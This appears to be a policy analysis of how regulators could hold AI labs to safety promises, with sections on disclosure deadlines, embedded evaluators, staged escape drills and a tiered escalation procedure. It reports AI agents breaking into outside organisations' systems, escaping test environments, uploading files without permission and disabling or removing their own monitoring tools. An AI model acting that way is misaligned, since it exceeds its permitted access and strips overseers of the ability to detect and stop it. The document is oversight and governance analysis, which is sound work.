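| Use the right channels | Named contacts in each government | Run an unannounced drill | 31 January 2027 | The message doesn't reach a named official within a day |
| Review tests back to November 2025 | A list of the data searched and the search methods | Hide realistic break-ins in the data and count how many the review finds | 31 March 2027 | It misses more than one in ten |
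| Monitor new models during training | Alarm logs, staff rotas and a list of alarms that staff switched off | Stage an escape without warning, then do it again later | February and August 2027 | No alarm sounds, or the run is still going ten minutes later |
| Set up an Australian taskforce | Members, budget and terms of reference | Check who is independent of OpenAI, and what the company did with the advice | Members by January, advice by June 2027 | No independent members, or no published advice |
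| Support a legal duty to disclose | OpenAI's submissions and lobbying on the planned law | Compare them with Kwon's evidence | When the bill reaches parliament | OpenAI lobbies to exempt incidents in training and testing |

The 48-hour limit is generous for a promise to act "immediately". OpenAI says it met that limit once, with New South Wales, so it would find it hard to argue that the limit is unreasonable.

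The table omits Kwon's promise to "adjust our approach" if more Australian incidents turn up, because almost any response would satisfy it. O'Leary made a similar promise to Canada when she committed OpenAI to "periodically assessing" the thresholds in its systems for detecting potential violence. A single assessment in 2031 could satisfy that promise. A regulator that hears such wording should ask for a date before the meeting ends.

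The review of old tests is the hardest of these to check. Sampling works well for 36 actions, but OpenAI's staff searched records of billions of runs, very few of which are likely to contain a break-in. If an inspector checked 3,000 runs that the review had cleared and found nothing wrong, she could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared runs contained a break-in. Among a billion runs, that could still mean up to a million missed break-ins. She would learn more by hiding known examples in the records and counting how many the review finds. If it finds 54 of 60, it probably catches about 90% of similar break-ins, though it could do worse with kinds nobody has thought of.

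An inspector should also ask why the period under review starts in November 2025, the date Kwon gave, when OpenAI has disclosed a case from October. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), in October and again in January, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. Neither upload was a break-in, and OpenAI may have a good reason for starting in November, such as having begun to run a new kind of agent then.

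### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for telling the public about misbehaving models, in its disclosure framework. It promised the framework on 5 September and gave itself a few weeks to write it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It published the framework 11 days after the promise.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. It set no fixed timetable for larger investigations, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company may choose to issue an early notice in these cases.

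The most serious incidents are therefore the ones without a deadline. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Publishing the details of a flaw before the victim has fixed it could help other attackers, which is a fair argument for waiting. But a company can warn the victim privately and tell the public that something has happened without explaining how. A regulator could set a deadline for this brief public notice and allow more time for the full report.

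Staff can also use the tracks to avoid the deadlines, by assigning an awkward case to a larger investigation. A regulator should ask what share of cases goes on each track and read a random sample of the files. It should also count the unpublished cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI's technical staff decide what to disclose, but an employee they overrule can appeal to senior leaders. If 30 employees appealed in a year and leaders backed none of them, the regulator would want to read those cases first.

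Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI meets its own deadlines, because they can see when it publishes a report but not when an employee first flagged the case. They can, however, check whether the company was the first to reveal an incident. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, in The Business Times, reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others made them public. Officials at OpenAI also knew about the German wiki case and chose not to disclose it because they didn't consider it a security incident.

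The new framework is broader, and a case can qualify without causing harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. So if outsiders in 2027 reveal another case like the wiki, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that its rules didn't cover it.

### The public evidence so far

Two months after the Sydney hearing, the best evidence is a single case of faster notification. OpenAI's warning to New South Wales took at most 48 hours, compared with at least 29 days for Medicare. KBC reported that Kwon credited the new real-time alarms for the faster warning, so detection may also have improved.

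A regulator could easily get a much larger sample. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. The company presumably knows when it identified each victim and when it wrote to them. Those dates would show how long warnings typically took before and after the prime minister's rebuke, and whether governments were warned faster than small companies.

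The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI noticed the September escape within minutes, but two agents disabled or removed monitoring tools in early October. Kwon may have kept to the exact wording of his promise, since he was talking about models in training and these agents were doing coding jobs. An inspector testing the alarms should still check whether an agent can turn them off.

Results from the taskforce and the review of old tests have not been published. It is too early to call this a broken promise, but it would be harder to excuse if they were still unpublished by the middle of 2027.

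Australia will soon test OpenAI's support for a reporting law. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach. It plans to require companies to report misbehaving AI and cyber incidents, and to set up a regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government intends to introduce the law in 2027. Until then, companies mostly decide whether to report these incidents to the government.

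The government has its own promises to keep. Under the recommendation on reporting, it need only "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports, and it hasn't released the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also hasn't decided how long companies will have to report, though those that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

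The law will also have to define when the reporting period starts. If it starts once a company has confirmed all the facts, a slow investigation will never make the report late. OpenAI spent at least 29 days gathering facts before it wrote to Services Australia, and it might have been on time under that rule. It would have been weeks late if the period started when an employee first had good reason to think that an agent had entered someone else's system.

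## What would a workable escalation procedure for AI labs need?

Under Australia's planned law, a regulator would hear about more failures at AI labs, but it would still have to decide what to do after a lab's second or third failure. In other industries, the regulators that got results could usually withhold a licence or something similar. They also had technical standards that companies accepted, inspectors who understood the work, and jurisdiction over the head office. Regulators of AI labs have less of each of these.

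### What regulators of AI labs lack

A lab in California can start its largest ever training run without asking anyone, whereas a nuclear plant needs a licence to run and Boeing needs an airworthiness certificate to deliver a plane. The US government may be blocking some releases informally. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified. If so, labs already face a hold point of sorts, but they can't know in advance how to pass it.

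A regulator dealing with repeated safety failures can test a lab by staging a model's escape and timing how long the lab takes to stop it. This is easier than predicting what a new model could do. Engineers agree on how to bolt a door plug into a plane, but there is no agreed way to show that an AI model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail for this reason, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They may be right where regulation depends on predicting what a new model could do.

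Many of the people who could inspect an AI lab work at one and earn far more than a government pays. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory to recruit them.

The United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading labs' head offices, but no US regulator has clear power to stop a lab from training a model. The EU's powers mainly cover what labs sell in Europe.

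Competition makes every lab reluctant to stop alone, because the delay would hurt that lab immediately while its rivals carried on. The same pressure would make a hold point effective.

AI also develops much faster than the industries these regulators oversee. Wells Fargo was still much the same bank after seven years under its cap, but a lab may have retired the model that escaped before inspectors finish reviewing the logs. Corrective actions should therefore cover what the lab will reuse with its next model, such as sandboxes, alarms and rules on who can stop a run.

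### Who would get access, and what they could stop

| Proposal | Who gets access | What triggers action | What the authority can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated continuous supervision | A permanent government team for each lab | The team's own judgement | Depends on the law; one version covers the release of models |
| Embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic | Six staff from METR | Nothing fixed | Nothing |
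| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Scheduled reviews, incident reports and whistleblowers; for an emergency halt, present or imminent severe harm | Training, internal use and release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government or licensed private testers, and embedded evaluators | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that outrun safeguards | Training, internal use and release |
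| Altman, May 2023 | A licensing agency and independent auditors | A model above a set level of capability, or a breach of safety standards | Work that needs the licence |
| Hassabis, 2025 | International inspectors | An unsafe project, not defined further | Not specified |

Dedicated continuous supervision comes mainly from banking. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such a team can ask for almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff at any time. It doesn't need to work in the building if it can see the company's records. Someone who has followed one lab for a year might notice that a weekly count of blocked escape attempts has stopped arriving. The team chooses what to look into, so the company can't easily prepare for inspection, but it also can't be sure what will get it into trouble.

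Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with much the same access as its employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting them. He wanted them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models.

Anthropic gave METR this access in October. The six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, is reviewing part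 of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Evaluators like these could help a regulator investigate a repeat failure, because they may have watched the lab attempt the first fix. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, recommends in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, such as a claim that a lab's monitoring would catch an agent that tried to switch the monitoring off. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if labs give the findings little weight in their decisions. Evaluators currently have no power to make a lab act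 on their findings.

ARI would put government examiners in charge from the start. Its blueprint covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards and name an officer responsible for carrying it out. Examiners would check whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination.

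In an emergency, a senior federal official could order a lab to stop developing or using a model. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An agent that ended up in a health portal and read some statistics probably wouldn't meet that standard. ARI's blueprint would also stop work while a lab and its regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, which would be more useful for repeat failures.

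Amodei would let the government step in earlier. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block the deployment of risky models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) extended this proposal to training and to a lab's internal use of its models. An agency would set capability thresholds and specify the safeguards a lab must have before passing each one. It could block a model that lacked them even if no disaster was imminent, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed column on the plan.

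He also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build its successors. If a lab produced such a model every 120 days and none of the wait overlapped with other work, each cycle would take 180 to 210 days. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would add only about 12% to a 120-day cycle.

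Amodei's company, Anthropic, has lobbied for weaker rules than he proposes. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an October draft that would have let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that passing his proposals will be one of his top priorities. Lawmakers could test that commitment by writing the proposals into a bill and asking Anthropic to support it, as Bullock suggests.

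Altman has changed his mind more than once. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for advanced AI work, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The Business Times reported that on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Somebody would have to measure that capability and stop a lab that reached the limit, so the proposal would again require a regulator with the power to halt work.

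Hassabis has suggested an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectorate could in principle cover Chinese labs as well as American ones, but governments would have to agree on it first.

None of these proposals clearly makes a lab's record of failed fixes a reason to stop its work. They rely mostly on judging how dangerous a model is, which is the question experts find hardest to answer.

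### Cost, capture, leaks, concealment and China

Supervising a lab is expensive, but there are few labs. Placing a team of 20 at each of six labs would take 120 people. At $500,000 each for pay and overheads, that comes to $60 million a year, or about what OpenAI's review of old tests costs in four months. The labs could pay through a levy. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb such costs more easily than new competitors. ARI's spending threshold deals with much of this problem by exempting small companies.

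Spending too little on auditing is also a risk. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a manager at the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects keeping up with the documents to take most of the METR team's time.

Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee, is harder to prevent. Supervisors who spend every day with a lab's staff may come to share their views or hope to join the lab. Labs also currently choose their own evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Westover and Sheffield fear that dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval".

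ARI proposes paying private examiners from a fund that the regulator runs, limiting how much of their income comes from any one lab, rotating them, and restricting job moves between examiners and labs. The drawback of rotation is that a new team takes months to learn how a lab works. Fixed triggers for escalation would also help, because a friendly supervisor couldn't quietly ignore a second failure.

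Labs worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets, and CNA reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Giving more people access does make a leak more likely. But outsiders can learn from the logs of an escape how an agent got out without learning how engineers built the model. If a trade secret is relevant to the risk, government examiners could read it on the lab's own computers, under a legal duty of confidentiality, and publish only their conclusion.

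A lab might also hide incidents if reporting them gets it into trouble. A regulator could discourage this by treating concealment as worse than the incident and being more lenient about problems that a lab finds and reports itself. ARI proposes protecting whistleblowers and never penalising a company for a truthful disclosure alone. Reports can still be accurate but useless. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law and another that it uses. A team inside the lab could compare both frameworks with what staff do.

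The last objection is that American rules would give China the lead. Hot Air points out that Chinese labs wouldn't be bound by Amodei's law and that one of their models recently came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's best on one index. Amodei replies that tighter controls on chip exports would preserve America's lead and give its labs time to be careful. That is a reasonable defence of slowing all American labs, though it depends on controls that smugglers have evaded before. Restricting a single lab after repeated failures is easier to defend, because its American rivals could keep working.

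### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is meant for a federal regulator with a permanent team at each lab. Before anything goes wrong, the lab names an accountable executive who controls enough staff, money and computing power to fix a safety problem. The time limits are starting points that the regulator would need to adjust with experience.

| Level | Trigger | Who must answer, and when | How the regulator verifies the fix | What the lab may not do |
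|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent enters an outsider's system without permission | The accountable executive warns the victim and the regulator within 24 hours, and explains the cause and the planned fix within 30 days | Tests the fix when the lab finishes it, and again six months later | Resume that kind of test or training before the fix works |
| 2 | Another incident with the same cause within 18 months, or a finished fix that inspectors find has stopped working | The chief executive, in person within 14 days, with a binding plan 30 days later | Stages escapes without warning | Increase the computing power it uses to train agents |
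| 3 | A third such incident, a false statement to the regulator, or a plan that has failed after six months | The chief executive and the board, within 14 days | Adds an outside review of management and confidential staff interviews | Train a more capable model, or start using one internally |

Level 3 is the full hold point. If severe harm is imminent, the regulator could issue an emergency order like ARI's at any level and go to court within 72 hours.

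At Level 1, the regulator writes down the cause of the incident before the lab starts its fix. The lab can ask an independent panel to change the wording, but not once another incident has happened. The wording should be broad enough to cover the same weakness in different software, and narrow enough that an engineer could fix the problem it describes.

An escape doesn't trigger Level 1 if the lab stops it before it reaches an outsider and reports it within a day. A lab also doesn't move up a level for a broken fix that it finds and reports itself, though it still has to repair the problem.

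To leave Level 2, the lab must stop two staged escapes, held at least three months apart, each within ten minutes, and finish every action that addresses the cause. The regulator lifts half of the restriction after the first success and the rest after the second, much as Australia's bank regulator lifted the Commonwealth Bank's extra capital requirement. A lab at Level 3 must return to Level 2 before it can leave the escalation procedure.

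### One repeat failure, step by step

Suppose this procedure applied to a lab in California whose agents twice broke into other organisations in the United States. The last column compares each step with the law at the end of 2026.

| Date | What happens | Does current law support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An agent under test reaches the internet through an internal file service and copies documents from a delivery company in Ohio. The lab warns the company and the regulator the next day | Mostly no. California requires reports only of narrowly defined incidents, normally within 15 days |
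| 2 April | The accountable executive explains the cause. The regulator records it as "agents can reach the internet through shared internal services" | No. Authorities can demand documents, but no AI law makes a named executive answer for the fix |
| 20 April | Inspectors try the file service, find that the lab has closed the route, and let testing resume | No. The lab could invite METR to check |
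| 18 July | Another agent gets out through a different internal service and enters a university's server. The lab calls it a new flaw, but the recorded cause covers it, so the case moves to Level 2 | No. New York's higher fines, from 2027, depend on earlier violations of its law, not on repeated escapes |
| 30 July | The chief executive answers questions, a day after inspectors questioned the head of security separately | Partly. A congressional committee could subpoena both |
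| 1 August | The regulator freezes the computing power for training agents | No. A court might order something similar after a lawsuit |
| 10 September | In a staged escape, the alarm sounds within a minute, but the run continues for 35 minutes because the duty engineer needs a vice-president's approval to stop it. The lab fails | No |
| 12 November | The lab stops another staged escape in four minutes, and the regulator lifts half of the freeze | No |
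| 15 February | The lab passes again, having finished its plan, and the freeze ends | No |

The engineers' alarm worked, but only senior management could authorize the person on duty to act on it. The September test reveals this problem, but a demonstration of the alarm would not have.

A lab could agree by contract now to most of these steps, including the staged escapes. But it could end a voluntary freeze whenever a rival released something better. A lab that sells models in Europe could make the staged tests harder to drop by offering them to the European Commission as a binding commitment.
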